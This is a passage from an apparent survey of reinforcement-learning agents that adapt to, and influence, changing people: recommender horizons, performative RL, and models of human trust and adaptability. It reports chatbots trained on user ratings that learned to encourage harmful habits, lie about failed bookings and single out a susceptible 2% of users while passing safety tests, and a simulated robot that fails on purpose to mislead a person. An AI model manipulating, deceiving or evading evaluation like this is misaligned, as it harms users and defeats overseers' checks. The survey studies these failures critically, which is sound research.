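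### Short horizons and penalties for change

An app that looks only one day ahead would show the article, because 6 is more than 3. Shortening the horizon removes influence that takes many steps to carry out and influence that lowers reward at first but raises it later. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step loses 100 points because Bob objects to it, and each later step earns 100 because he no longer does, so the total becomes positive only at the third step. They also consider people whose preferences can change from one set to another but not back. They prove that if the best long-run average reward is clearly higher after the change, an agent that follows the real-time standard will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

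A short horizon has the opposite effect when influencing people raises reward now but lowers it later. Clickbait gets clicks today but makes users distrust the next recommendation, and a one-step agent ignores that distrust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Short horizons also fail to prevent influence when the agent can influence people without giving up immediate reward. If the user had rated the video 7 from the start, the one-day app would have shown it and changed the user's tastes as a side effect. A short horizon can also prevent useful influence, since a tutor that plans one exercise at a time may never teach anything hard.

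A designer could instead keep the long horizon and subtract a penalty for induced change. In the app example, changing the user gains only 1 point, so any larger penalty removes the incentive. Measuring the change is difficult because the designer needs to know what the user's tastes would have been without the app, but the app's records cover only people who used it. The penalty also applies equally to the piano lesson and the outrage video. Some researchers want agents to influence people. Carroll and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hong and others on beneficial influence in settings where it is clear what counts as a good result. Influence can also steady a partner's behaviour, as the next section describes.

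### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

The first experiments were with recommender systems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite studies by Carroll and others (2022) and Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) as evidence that maximising user feedback can create incentives for harmful influence. They then looked for the same effect in chatbots.

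They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round they collected conversations, trained the chatbot on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and began again with the updated chatbot. There were four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and gave better ratings to replies that encouraged it.
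- In booking chats, the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In political chats, users asked about contested issues in a way that revealed their own views.

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged the temptations, reported bookings that had never gone through, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme opinions. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, showed the same pattern.

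The advice chats are closest to the two-day example because the chatbot's first reply affects what the user does, and how the user experiences it affects the later rating. Williams and colleagues made the simulated users enjoy the harmful activity in the short term, so the setup rewarded the chatbot for influencing them. They call this setup unrealistic for users in general, but argue that a chatbot could find the few real users who respond this way.

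Their most important experiment supports that argument. They made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information, even when it did not describe them as gullible, and gave everyone else proper advice. Such a chatbot is hard to catch because a tester who tries it with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of meeting no susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

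The attempted remedies were disappointing. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved scores on the safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking chats, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying but led it to learn a form of manipulation that is harder to detect. It talked users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

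These results show that training on ratings can produce manipulation when some raters reward it. The users were language models following instructions, so the results don't show how many real users would reward manipulation. They also don't show a chatbot slowly reshaping someone's preferences, because the conversations lasted one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training on the shorter ones.

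A more recent study with people, *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), reports that manipulative output still affected their behaviour a week later, and that those with repeated exposure recovered less. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh would have no record of either effect, so its environment would be history-dependent in the sense used here. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether those tactics change what people believe and do when their decisions have real stakes. The separation matters because a tactic that fails on most people may still work on a susceptible few.

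Personalisation could make such people easier to find. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours models that learn each user's preferences, but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards its own objectives and then satisfies the preferences it has created. The experiment with 2% of users suggests that a chatbot could begin this with a few clues about who will reward it, rather than a detailed profile.

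### Is the user a static environment?

In the 2026 talk *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Jaques argues that language models give dangerous instructions, say inappropriate things and manipulate their users because safety training treats the user as a static environment. Jaques describes users as "dynamic, non-stationary, best-responding agents" and proposes training models with multi-agent methods that adapt to the user.

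Developers usually protect a language model from users who attack it by collecting attacks that work, training the model to resist them and waiting for new ones. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a single model play both attacker and defender, so that each role keeps adapting to the other. Another model scores the replies, and the attacker gains what the defender loses. The defender can always score zero by refusing, so if the two roles reach an equilibrium, no attack can push the defender's score below zero, and every reply counts as safe. In tests, the method cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95% in models that already had safety training.

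Jaques describes this procedure as able to produce a "provably safe" model, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem applies only at an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say is hard to reach in practice, and "safe" means rated safe by the scoring model. The game also does not model how a chatbot changes a person over several weeks.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55, chosen at random, could use a language model as they liked. Roughly half of the 55 relied on it heavily, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who had no access. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them. People who only asked the model for information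 or advice wrote much like those without access.

Participants chose how heavily to use the model, and those with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write for them. A second study avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision, and had three language models revise the same drafts. The models made larger changes than the students, whose edits were small and varied in direction, and the models' changes all went in a similar direction. The models sometimes altered the conclusion even when instructed to correct only the grammar.

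This is good evidence that language models change what people's texts say, but weaker evidence that they change people. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be the cause, but they did not test this. The finding on satisfaction may matter more for safety. If people are equally happy with a text that no longer says what they think, their ratings will not show the problem and training on those ratings will not correct it.

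Jaques is right that a model trained on fixed data cannot learn how users react to it. But "best-responding", which means always responding in one's own best interest, fits a determined attacker better than most users. People in the experiments described earlier followed simple, partly random rules, and a chatbot can exploit such people more easily than it can exploit best-responders.

### When a whole population adapts

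A system with millions of users can change its environment even if it changes each person only slightly. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced this idea for predictive systems, whose forecasts can alter the behaviour they forecast. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended it to agents that act. Once self-driving cars are on the road, for example, pedestrians and other drivers may start to behave differently from those in the cars' training data.

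In this framework every policy π has its own environment, with its own rewards and transition probabilities. Let V with subscript π′ and superscript π be the value of following π in the environment that people create in response to π′. Two kinds of policy then matter:

$$\text{stable: } \pi_S \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi_S} \qquad\qquad \text{optimal: } \pi_P \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{\pi}$$

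A *stable* policy is the best one for the environment it has created, so retraining on new data would not change it. An *optimal* policy gets the most reward when its effect on the environment is included.

The two can differ even with one state and two actions. Mandal and colleagues give an abstract example that fits an assistant choosing between pleasant answers and unwelcome truths. It tells the truth with probability θ. Each unwelcome truth earns ½ − εθ, and each pleasant answer earns ½ + εθ, because users value praise more when the assistant doesn't always give it. The average reward is

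$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\,\theta\,(1 - 2\theta)$$

which is highest at θ = ¼. With ε = 0.2, this optimal policy earns 0.525 per answer. But in the data it produces, pleasant answers earn 0.55 and unwelcome truths 0.45, so an engineer who retrains on the data will drop the truths. Users then stop valuing the praise, and the reward settles at 0.5. That policy is stable, and it is worse. Re-estimating the person's behaviour at the doorway led to a stable policy in the same way.

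A policy can be optimal without being better for people. Suppose a whole population's tastes follow the recommendation app as the single user's did. Showing only articles is stable because users then prefer articles, 6 to 3, and showing only videos is stable because they then prefer videos, 10 to 2. The optimal policy is to show videos, since 10 is more than 6. This definition of optimal uses the ratings people give after the policy has changed their tastes, which is the real-time standard again. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises repeated retraining for settling on stable policies that may get less reward, and proposes a method that aims to find the optimal one. If the reward is engagement, such a method would be better at finding ways to change people that increase engagement.

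### When retraining settles down

Repeated retraining means deploying a policy, letting people respond, finding the best policy for the new environment as if it were fixed, and starting again. Mandal and colleagues prove that this converges if people respond smoothly, so that a small change in policy causes only a small change in rewards and transitions. They also need a term in the objective, with weight λ, that discourages the agent from concentrating on a few states and actions. It is enough that

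$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r + 5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where S is here the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy.

The condition requires a very large λ. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at only 0.01, λ must be about 2 million, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so the agent would spread its visits evenly and almost ignore the reward. Retraining often converges with a much smaller λ, as a simulation in the same paper shows. One agent steered a figure across a grid, and other agents could override its moves by accepting a penalty. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the others responded gradually to changes in the agent's policy, but not when they responded abruptly. A crowd that suddenly stops using a crossing after one accident is closer to the abrupt case. *Performative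 Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result beyond problems whose states fit in a small table.

*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption of smooth responses. The learner then needs a mixture of policies, from which it draws one at random for each episode. Such a mixture can always reach *local* stability, meaning roughly that no small adjustment would improve it in the environments it creates, but not always *global* stability, meaning that no other policy would do better in those environments. Mandal gives an example in which a mixture is perfectly stable locally, but every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. The theory assumes that the environment responds to the policy drawn for that episode, so it doesn't cover people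 who remember earlier episodes and respond to the mixture as a whole.

### Gradual change as a form of memory

The basic framework has people adjust fully as soon as the policy changes. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let them adjust over time. The transition probabilities in round t depend on the new policy and on the previous environment:

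$$P_t = \mathcal{P}(\pi_t, P_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

and similarly for the rewards r. The previous environment works as the population's memory. A parameter ε below 1 limits how much of it survives each round. At ε = 0.5, a difference between two starting points shrinks to less than a tenth after four rounds under the same policy. At ε = 0.9 that takes 22 rounds.

An engineer who retrains after every round is often fitting a policy to people who are still reacting to the previous one. Rank and colleagues prove a bound under which retraining every round takes 5.6 times as many retrainings at ε = 0.9 as at ε = 0.5. Keeping each policy in place for several rounds lets people settle before the next update. This needs fewer retrainings, but it also leaves a harmful policy in place longer. The method Rank and colleagues propose keeps the waiting period but learns from the data of every round in it,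 not only the last. In their simulations, it converged much faster than the other methods.

Because ε is below 1, every past policy eventually loses its effect, and the population ends up in the same condition regardless of how it started. This assumption may be reasonable for habits on a website. It leaves out permanent effects, such as injuries, lost trust, or Bob's conversion, which are often the ones safety limits exist to prevent.

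### Several agents acting on the same people

The one-day app was safe in the original example, where it showed the article. Suppose a competing app shows the user a video that evening. The next day the user rates videos 10 and articles 2, so the first app switches to videos too. An agent with a short horizon won't sacrifice immediate reward to change someone, but it can still exploit a change that another agent has made.

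Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, have this kind of interaction in mind. An AI assistant may change its users' preferences, and competing agents may then adapt their strategies to take advantage. Their theory covers *potential games*, in which a single function records how much any agent gains by changing its own policy, as in some models of traffic congestion. They prove that if the environment responds smoothly, there is a joint policy that no agent would abandon in the environment it creates. This stable equilibrium is also close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent could gain even after taking account of how its own change would shift the environment. The most any agent could gain is

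$$\delta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\omega_r + \frac{\gamma\,\omega_p\sqrt{S}}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where ω_r and ω_p measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the agents. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, δ is 9.1, and no policy can earn more than 10. At realistic horizons, then, the theorem allows almost any agent to have a strong reason to move people somewhere else.

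Agents with opposed aims may not fit a potential game. Tilbury and Hoey (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Human Social Factors in Climate Change Mitigation*, imagine one group of agents persuading people to act on climate change while another group, perhaps working for an oil company, persuades the same people not to. They propose simulating this before any trial with people, and report no results. They also cite an experiment that shows how hard such influence is to control. When households learned the average energy use in their area, heavy users cut back but light users began to use more. Adding a smiley face to the message for light users reduced this increase. An agent that learned only from the average response could miss a harmful effect on one group, and a second agent's messages would make the cause even harder to trace.

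*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* proposes a way to remove the incentive to manipulate. It considers two people, each with an AI assistant that learns what its person wants by watching what people do. In its example, the assistants make two types of vaccine, and the two people want different proportions of each. One assistant can incapacitate the other person so that the other assistant never learns what that person wants. The first assistant is manipulating the person in order to influence the other assistant's reward function.

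The proposed remedy is a *shared value prior*, which means that designers build each assistant to assume that all people want similar things. An assistant can then also learn about its own person from the other person's choices, and suppressing those choices would destroy useful evidence. The incentive to manipulate the other person disappears if the evidence is worth more to the assistant than the manipulation.

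How long that lasts depends on how sure the assistant already is. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing which of two vaccines its person prefers, and the other person's stated preference matches the right answer 90% of the time. If the assistant has no idea, seeing that preference raises its chance of being right from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.4 in expected reward. If it is already 85% sure, the gain is 0.05. If it is 95% sure, the gain is zero, because it would stick to its guess whatever the other person said. At that point, any benefit from manipulation, however small, is enough to make manipulation worthwhile for the assistant.

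The proposal lists this limit and several others. The assumption may be false, and a false assumption could itself cause conflict. Manipulation can also be informative, since whether someone gives in to a threat reveals something about their preferences. An assistant that values information might interrogate the other person relentlessly. A commenter adds that the protection weakens as the number of people grows, because an assistant that has learned enough from some of them loses nothing by manipulating the rest.

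## Giving the agent a memory or a model of the person's hidden state

Storing one extra bit, whether the robot went or waited last time, restores the Markov property at the doorway. Designers seldom know so exactly what a person remembers. They can give the agent a record of the past and train it to pick out what matters, or they can guess which hidden state, such as trust or boldness, past events act through and have the agent estimate it. Estimating a guessed state can work with little data if the guess is right, whereas learning from a record usually needs more data but assumes less about the person.

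### A record of the past

The simplest record is a fixed window of the last K observations and actions, which the agent receives at each step along with the current observation. This is enough if its partners use K-memory strategies and their rules stay the same. A neural network doesn't have to be trained on every possible window, because it generalises from similar ones, but it isn't guaranteed to generalise correctly to rare ones.

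A recurrent network replaces the window with a running summary h:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1})$$

Here o is the latest observation, a the agent's previous action and f a function that the network learns. The network doesn't have to discard information after K steps, so it could in principle record a single collision and keep it forever. But it first has to learn during training that the collision is worth keeping, which is hard when the effects appear thousands of steps later. Engineers also usually clear h at the start of each episode. If every meeting at the doorway is a separate episode, a robot with a recurrent network starts each one with an empty memory and does no better than a robot without memory.

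A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, keeps each step in a long window and learns which ones matter. It can pick out a single event more easily than a recurrent network can, but it loses anything outside the window.

### A belief about the person

The alternative is to name a hidden human state θ and keep a belief b(θ) over its possible values. After the agent takes action a in state s, reaches state s′ and observes the person's response o, the new belief is

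$$b'(\theta') = \eta\; P(o \mid s', \theta') \sum_{\theta} P(\theta' \mid \theta, s, a)\, b(\theta)$$

The sum accounts for possible changes in the hidden state since the last step. The factor in front of it gives more weight to the values that made the response likely, and η scales the result so the probabilities add up to 1.

Take the two kinds of visitor from the earlier doorway example, who differ only after the robot has waited. The bold kind then steps in with probability 0.5 and the cautious kind with probability 0.1. Suppose also that a visitor's mood can change, so that a bold visitor becomes cautious by the next meeting with probability 0.1, and the other way round. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the visitor is bold, and it waits. The possible change of mood leaves the belief at 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. At the next meeting the visitor steps in, and the belief becomes

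$$b'(\text{bold}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.83$$

By the meeting after that, the mood may have changed again, so the belief falls to 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77. If the robot waited both times, it should now expect the visitor to step in with probability 0.77 × 0.5 + 0.23 × 0.1 ≈ 0.41, up from 0.30 before it had seen anything.

If the model is right, the observed state and the belief together have the Markov property, because the next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and what the robot sees. The robot can then plan over beliefs much as it would over ordinary states. Its plan can include actions taken mainly to learn about the person, which Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) call information-seeking actions in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. Waiting at the doorway is one such action.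 Both kinds of visitor respond in the same way when the robot goes, so a robot that always goes never learns which kind it has met.

### Willingness to adapt

Suppose a robot and a person carry a table out of a room, and only one of them can face the door. The robot's sensor points forwards, so the job goes better if the robot faces the door, but the person doesn't know this and may start turning the table the other way. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes the person with a *bounded-memory adaptation model*. The person follows one of a few *modes*, or ways of doing the task. The person infers the robot's mode from the last k steps, then switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps their own.

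The hidden variable is α, the person's adaptability. It differs between people but stays fixed during the task, while the person's mode changes. Keeping every detail of the k steps in the window would produce the explosion of states described earlier, so Nikolaidis and colleagues keep only the mode that each partner followed most often in those steps.

The robot learns the person's adaptability, α, from disagreements. Suppose it initially considers the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 equally likely. When the robot pushes the table one way, the person keeps pushing the other way with probability 1 − α. After one such refusal, the five probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average value of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to 0.17. The table doesn't move while the two disagree, so a robot whose goal is to finish the job will soon give in.

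In an online experiment with 69 people, who watched videos of the table task, participants were significantly more likely to adopt the robot's way with this robot than with one that had learned to follow their preference. Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues report in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*, the original account of the model, that people also found it more trustworthy than a robot that always insisted, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). The researchers expected stubborn participants to trust the robot more over repeated trials and then to adapt more, but a follow-up experiment with 43 people did not support this. Another follow-up, with 58 people, found that those who had not adapted in the table task were also less likely to adapt when they met a robot in a hallway, which is evidence that α measures something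 about the person and not only about the task.

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) tested the model on a real robot arm that 51 people steered by joystick towards one of two bottles. The person's current goal was now hidden from the robot, along with their adaptability. The robot's reward was 10 for the bottle the participant initially wanted and 11 for the other. Each step of disagreement reduced the reward by 0.32, so, ignoring discounting, the extra point offset about three steps of disagreement.

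With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 participants ended on the robot's choice of bottle. With a robot that followed the person, only 2 of 17 changed goal at any point. A third robot ignored the joystick and always fetched the better bottle, but people trusted it less. A memory of one step was enough, because most of those who changed their minds did so in response to the robot's previous action. People also show short memories in repeated games.

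Trust ratings were not significantly lower for the adaptive robot than for the obedient one, but with groups this small, that is only weak evidence that people trusted them equally. The robot was right about which bottle was better only because the researchers had arranged it. If the robot's reward were wrong, the same method would lead adaptable people to the worse bottle.

### Trust

A person's trust in a robot depends on what the robot has done, and it affects whether the person steps in. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, therefore use trust as a compact stand-in for the whole history. In their *trust-POMDP*, the hidden variable θ is trust on a scale from 1 to 7. It moves according to

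$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_e\,\theta_t + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e)$$

where e is what just happened, for example that the robot picked up a bottle, dropped it or had the person take over. Each outcome has its own coefficients. Chen and colleagues estimated them from 222 people who watched videos of a robot clearing a table and rated their trust after each object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and the fall was steeper from a higher level.

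A second part of the model connects trust with action. The person forms an estimate q of the robot's chance of success, which rises with trust, and lets the robot carry on with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = q\,r_S + (1-q)\,r_F$$

where r_S and r_F are the rewards for success and failure. For a wine glass these were 3 and −9. Someone who gives the robot a 75% chance is then evenly split between letting it continue and taking over. At 90% they let it continue 86% of the time, and at 60% only 14%. This fitted people's choices better than a model without trust, with a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4. That is a small gain for a model with twice as many parameters per object.

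The experiments were more convincing. A robot had to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. A robot that ignored trust started with the glass, which earned the most reward, while the trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Among 201 people online, interventions were 54% lower for the can and 31% lower for the glass with the trust-aware robot. With a real robot and 20 people, they fell by 71% for the glass, and nobody intervened on the can. Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed rule of "easy objects first", which might have done as well.

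Fewer interventions were an improvement only because this robot never failed. Chen and colleagues therefore simulated one that dropped the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try had an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so it was much better for the person to take over. Under the planner's policy, the robot reached for the can first to see whether the person would stop it. If the person didn't, the robot inferred that they trusted it too much and dropped the bottles on purpose, so that they would step in when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36, against −1.65 for one that tried to maximise trust.

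The result is a good argument against increasing trust without limit. But the robot protected the glass by misleading the person about how well it handles bottles. Chen and colleagues note that their robot arm could not talk. A robot that can talk should instead tell the person that it is bad at handling glasses.

*Getting to Know One Another* (2020) adds the partners' intentions and capabilities to the hidden state and reports better team performance and higher trust over repeated interactions. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) lets trust depend on the type of incident, how the robot handled it and whether the person took over. It states the task in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must happen and in what order.

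### Strategies that change between meetings

Both of these approaches need a designer to name the hidden variable. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, let the agent learn one instead. They give the example of a driver who slows down behind a self-driving car, finds that it braked for no reason, and overtakes it without hesitation the next day. In their model the other party has a strategy z that stays fixed during a meeting and changes afterwards, depending on what happened. If τ is the record of meeting i, then

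$$z_{i+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid z_i, \tau_i)$$

One network compresses the record of the last meeting into eight numbers. A second network uses them, along with the agent's actions, to predict what will happen in the next meeting. Both networks learn from the prediction errors, so nobody needs to label the strategies. The agent's policy then takes the eight numbers as an extra input.

Xie and colleagues tested this in air hockey between two robot arms. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last stopped the puck. A blocker without a model of strategies learned to guard one half of the table and stopped 44% of shots, while one using the full method stopped 91%. When blocks on the left earned a bonus, the full method also learned to influence the striker, which shot left 41% of the time. The maximum is 50% for a striker that never repeats a target. As with the recommendation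 app, influence increased the blocker's reward over time, even though the reward had no term for it.

The evidence with people is limited. One expert player took 40 shots at each of two robots. The robot without a strategy model blocked 18, and the robot that predicted the player's strategy without trying to influence it blocked 29. The player followed the same rule as the robot striker, so the test doesn't show that the method can discover how people change. The full version, which also tries to influence strategy, was too brittle to use with people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when human shots were less precise than a robot's.

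If a changing partner is hard to learn about, an agent can try to make the partner stop changing. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, add a term to the reward that penalises changes of strategy:

$$R = (1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, d(z_j, z_{j-1})$$

where d is the distance between the partner's estimated strategies in two consecutive meetings and β sets how much stability counts. Once the strategy stays put, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. In one of seven simulated tasks, a fast car has to pass a slow one before a hazard in the middle lane. If it moves left early enough, the slow driver learns to keep right. Otherwise the slow driver tries to cut it off next time, in whichever lane it used before. The method learned to pass early on the left and was the only one in the comparison to avoid every collision.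 Methods without the stability term kept chasing a driver who kept changing.

People use conventions such as passing on the left because they make everyone safer. But a person's behaviour can be stable even when they are treated badly. The stability term does not distinguish a pedestrian who has agreed on a convention from one who is too frightened to cross in front of a car. Wang and colleagues did not test human partners, and they say that how to stabilise people's behaviour needs further study.

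People can also change their minds during an interaction. *A behavioural transformer for effective collaboration* (Mon-Williams, Stouraitis and Vijayakumar, 2023) addresses this with BeTrans, a small transformer that re-estimates the person's hidden strategy at every step from the last 25 steps. It learns to output whatever summary best predicts the next states and rewards, rather than computing a belief by Bayes' rule. In the paper's test, a robot and a simulated person pass a ball back and forth, and the hidden variable is where the person will aim. This depends on a lasting preference, the previous episode and the previous action, in proportions that vary between simulated people.

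When the aim changed only between episodes, BeTrans and both versions of Xie and colleagues' method learned to play perfectly, and BeTrans learned fastest. When the aim changed within an episode, only BeTrans reached the best policy. Its lead was larger when the aim depended on the previous ten episodes. These simulated people were completely predictable from their history, whereas the best models of real people fail to predict almost a third of their choices. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, 25 steps cover two and a half seconds.

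### How these methods treat harm

| Method | Hidden variable | Partners in the tests | Where harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-memory adaptation (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | Adaptability, and in one version the current goal | People | Nowhere; disagreement has a price |
| Trust-POMDP (Chen and colleagues) | Trust from 1 to 7 | People; simulation for the robot that fails | A price: −4 for a dropped can, −9 for a glass |
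| Learned strategies (Xie and colleagues) | Eight learned numbers | Robots, programs and one person | A penalty, if any, in the task's reward |
| Stabilising a partner (Wang and colleagues) | A learned strategy | Programs | A price: −1 for a collision |
| BeTrans (Mon-Williams and colleagues) | A learned strategy | Programs | Nowhere |

None of the methods in the table sets a limit on harm. Those that account for harm treat it as a penalty that enough reward can outweigh, and the researchers count how often it occurs. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of the wider field, lists the outcomes of the original bounded-memory study as effectiveness, performance and trust. A designer could add a limit on harm to any of these models, since the agent's belief about the person's hidden state restores the Markov property that constrained methods need, but the limit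 would be only as reliable as that belief.

### Whether an agent uses its memory

A trained agent may not use the memory included in its design. In the prediction game of Tessera and colleagues, described earlier, agents without observations did nearly as well in training as recurrent agents. The recurrent agents' score fell from 9.97 to 4.80 when fixed partners replaced two of the four agents.

Tessera and colleagues also measured the *mutual information* between the memory in each agent's network and the agent's actions, which is how much one reveals about the other. It was low for the agents that trained together and clearly higher for those that trained alongside partners with fixed cycles. The same type of network relied on its memory only in the task where it could not succeed without it.

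Common benchmarks are often too easy to test an agent's memory. In Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, memoryless agents did almost as well as recurrent ones, perhaps partly because the agents could see the whole discard pile, so the current observation already contained much of the history. In simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents, memoryless agents did better than recurrent ones. Recurrent agents had a large advantage only in a combat game with random starting positions, where agents must infer what their teammates can see.

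An agent's training partners matter as well as its network. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) used Overcooked, a game about two cooks making soup together. Recurrent agents trained with partners of varied ability delivered 9.43 soups per episode with partners they had never met. Recurrent agents trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and memoryless agents delivered 1.08. The most successful agents learned to model their partners without being designed to, because their partners differed in ways that affected the reward. All of these partners were programs, and people differ in more ways than skill.

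An agent with a memory can take the past into account, but it may not do so. An engineer can test this by putting the agent in the same situation after two different histories. A doorway robot that uses its memory well should choose differently after a wait than after a go. If it acts the same way both times, its memory makes no difference there, whatever its training score. If it acts differently, the past is affecting its action, but the effect may still be wrong, so the engineer also has to check the near misses. The test covers only the histories that the engineer thinks of trying.

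### When the hidden variable is wrong

A belief can represent uncertainty only about the possibilities included in the model. Suppose the doorway robot assumes that visitors never change type. In 50 meetings that followed a wait, one visitor stepped in five times, as a cautious person would. If the robot started from even odds, it now believes at about 100 million to one that this visitor is cautious. Then the visitor gets used to the robot and becomes bold. On average, it will take about 36 more meetings after a wait for the belief to return to even odds. For most of that time, the robot is almost certain that the visitor steps in 10% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

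The model can correct this by including a small chance that the person's type changes between meetings. With a 1% chance, three step-ins in a row are enough to make "bold" the more likely type, compared with twelve if the model assumes the type never changes. The drawback is an occasional false alarm, since a cautious visitor will step in three times in a row about once in a thousand sets of three.

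Other mistakes are harder to correct because nobody has thought of the missing variable. A person who suddenly lets a robot arm continue may trust it more, or may be tired or looking at a phone. A robot that models only trust treats all three as growing trust, and reaches for the wine glass when nobody is watching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single number may not be enough to represent trust, and that trust may differ between a machine's functions. Frattolillo, Brandizzi and colleagues, in *Towards Computational Models for Reinforcement Learning in Human-AI teams*, cite a survey that found more than 300 definitions of trust. They propose a general form in which trust depends on what the trusting party observes, what the other party does, the reward and, optionally, beliefs and communication. They leave the hard part, choosing the function, to each application.

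With a learned summary, the designer doesn't have to name the hidden variable, but the summary reflects only what happened during training. If no partner in the data ever panicked, nothing in training would have led the network to use any of its eight numbers to represent panic. When a new person panics, the agent will act on whichever familiar strategy their behaviour most resembles. An engineer can compare a trust model's estimates with what people report on a questionnaire, but a learned summary is harder to check because its eight numbers have no names.

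### The cost of finding out and of planning

To learn about a person, a robot often has to do something whose outcome depends on the person's hidden state. The robot at the doorway can do this safely by waiting, then waiting again at the next meeting while it watches whether the visitor steps in. It loses only time. The bottle-fetching arm could also test the person with little to lose, by moving straight ahead between the two bottles and seeing which way the person pushed the joystick.

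Other questions have no such harmless test. A car may have to edge into a driver's path to find out whether the driver will give way, and a robot may have to begin something its supervisor ought to stop to find out whether the supervisor is paying attention. A planner that weighs harm against benefit will probe whenever the information is worth more than the expected damage, even though the person has not agreed to the risk. Probing can also change the behavior it is meant to reveal. A driver who had to brake during such a test may be less willing to give way next time.

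The remaining limit is computation. A belief over even two types can take any value between 0 and 1, so a planner has to account for infinitely many possible beliefs and how each action would change them. Exact solutions can be computed only for small problems. When several agents each see only part of the situation, every agent also needs a belief about the others' information. Tessera and colleagues cite a proof that solving this multi-agent problem exactly belongs to a class of problems whose worst cases take exponential time.

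Researchers keep these models small and solve them approximately. The bottle-fetching robot's model had only 520 states, the product of 52 observable states, five levels of adaptability and two goals. Its solver can handle hundreds of thousands. But each extra step of memory multiplies the observable states by up to three, one for each action the robot could have taken. With a memory of ten steps instead of one, the model could grow to about ten million states, even though the task involves only two bottles and a joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest replacing long histories with a few features, but this again raises the question of which features of the past the person is reacting to.

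## Safety limits that depend on the whole episode

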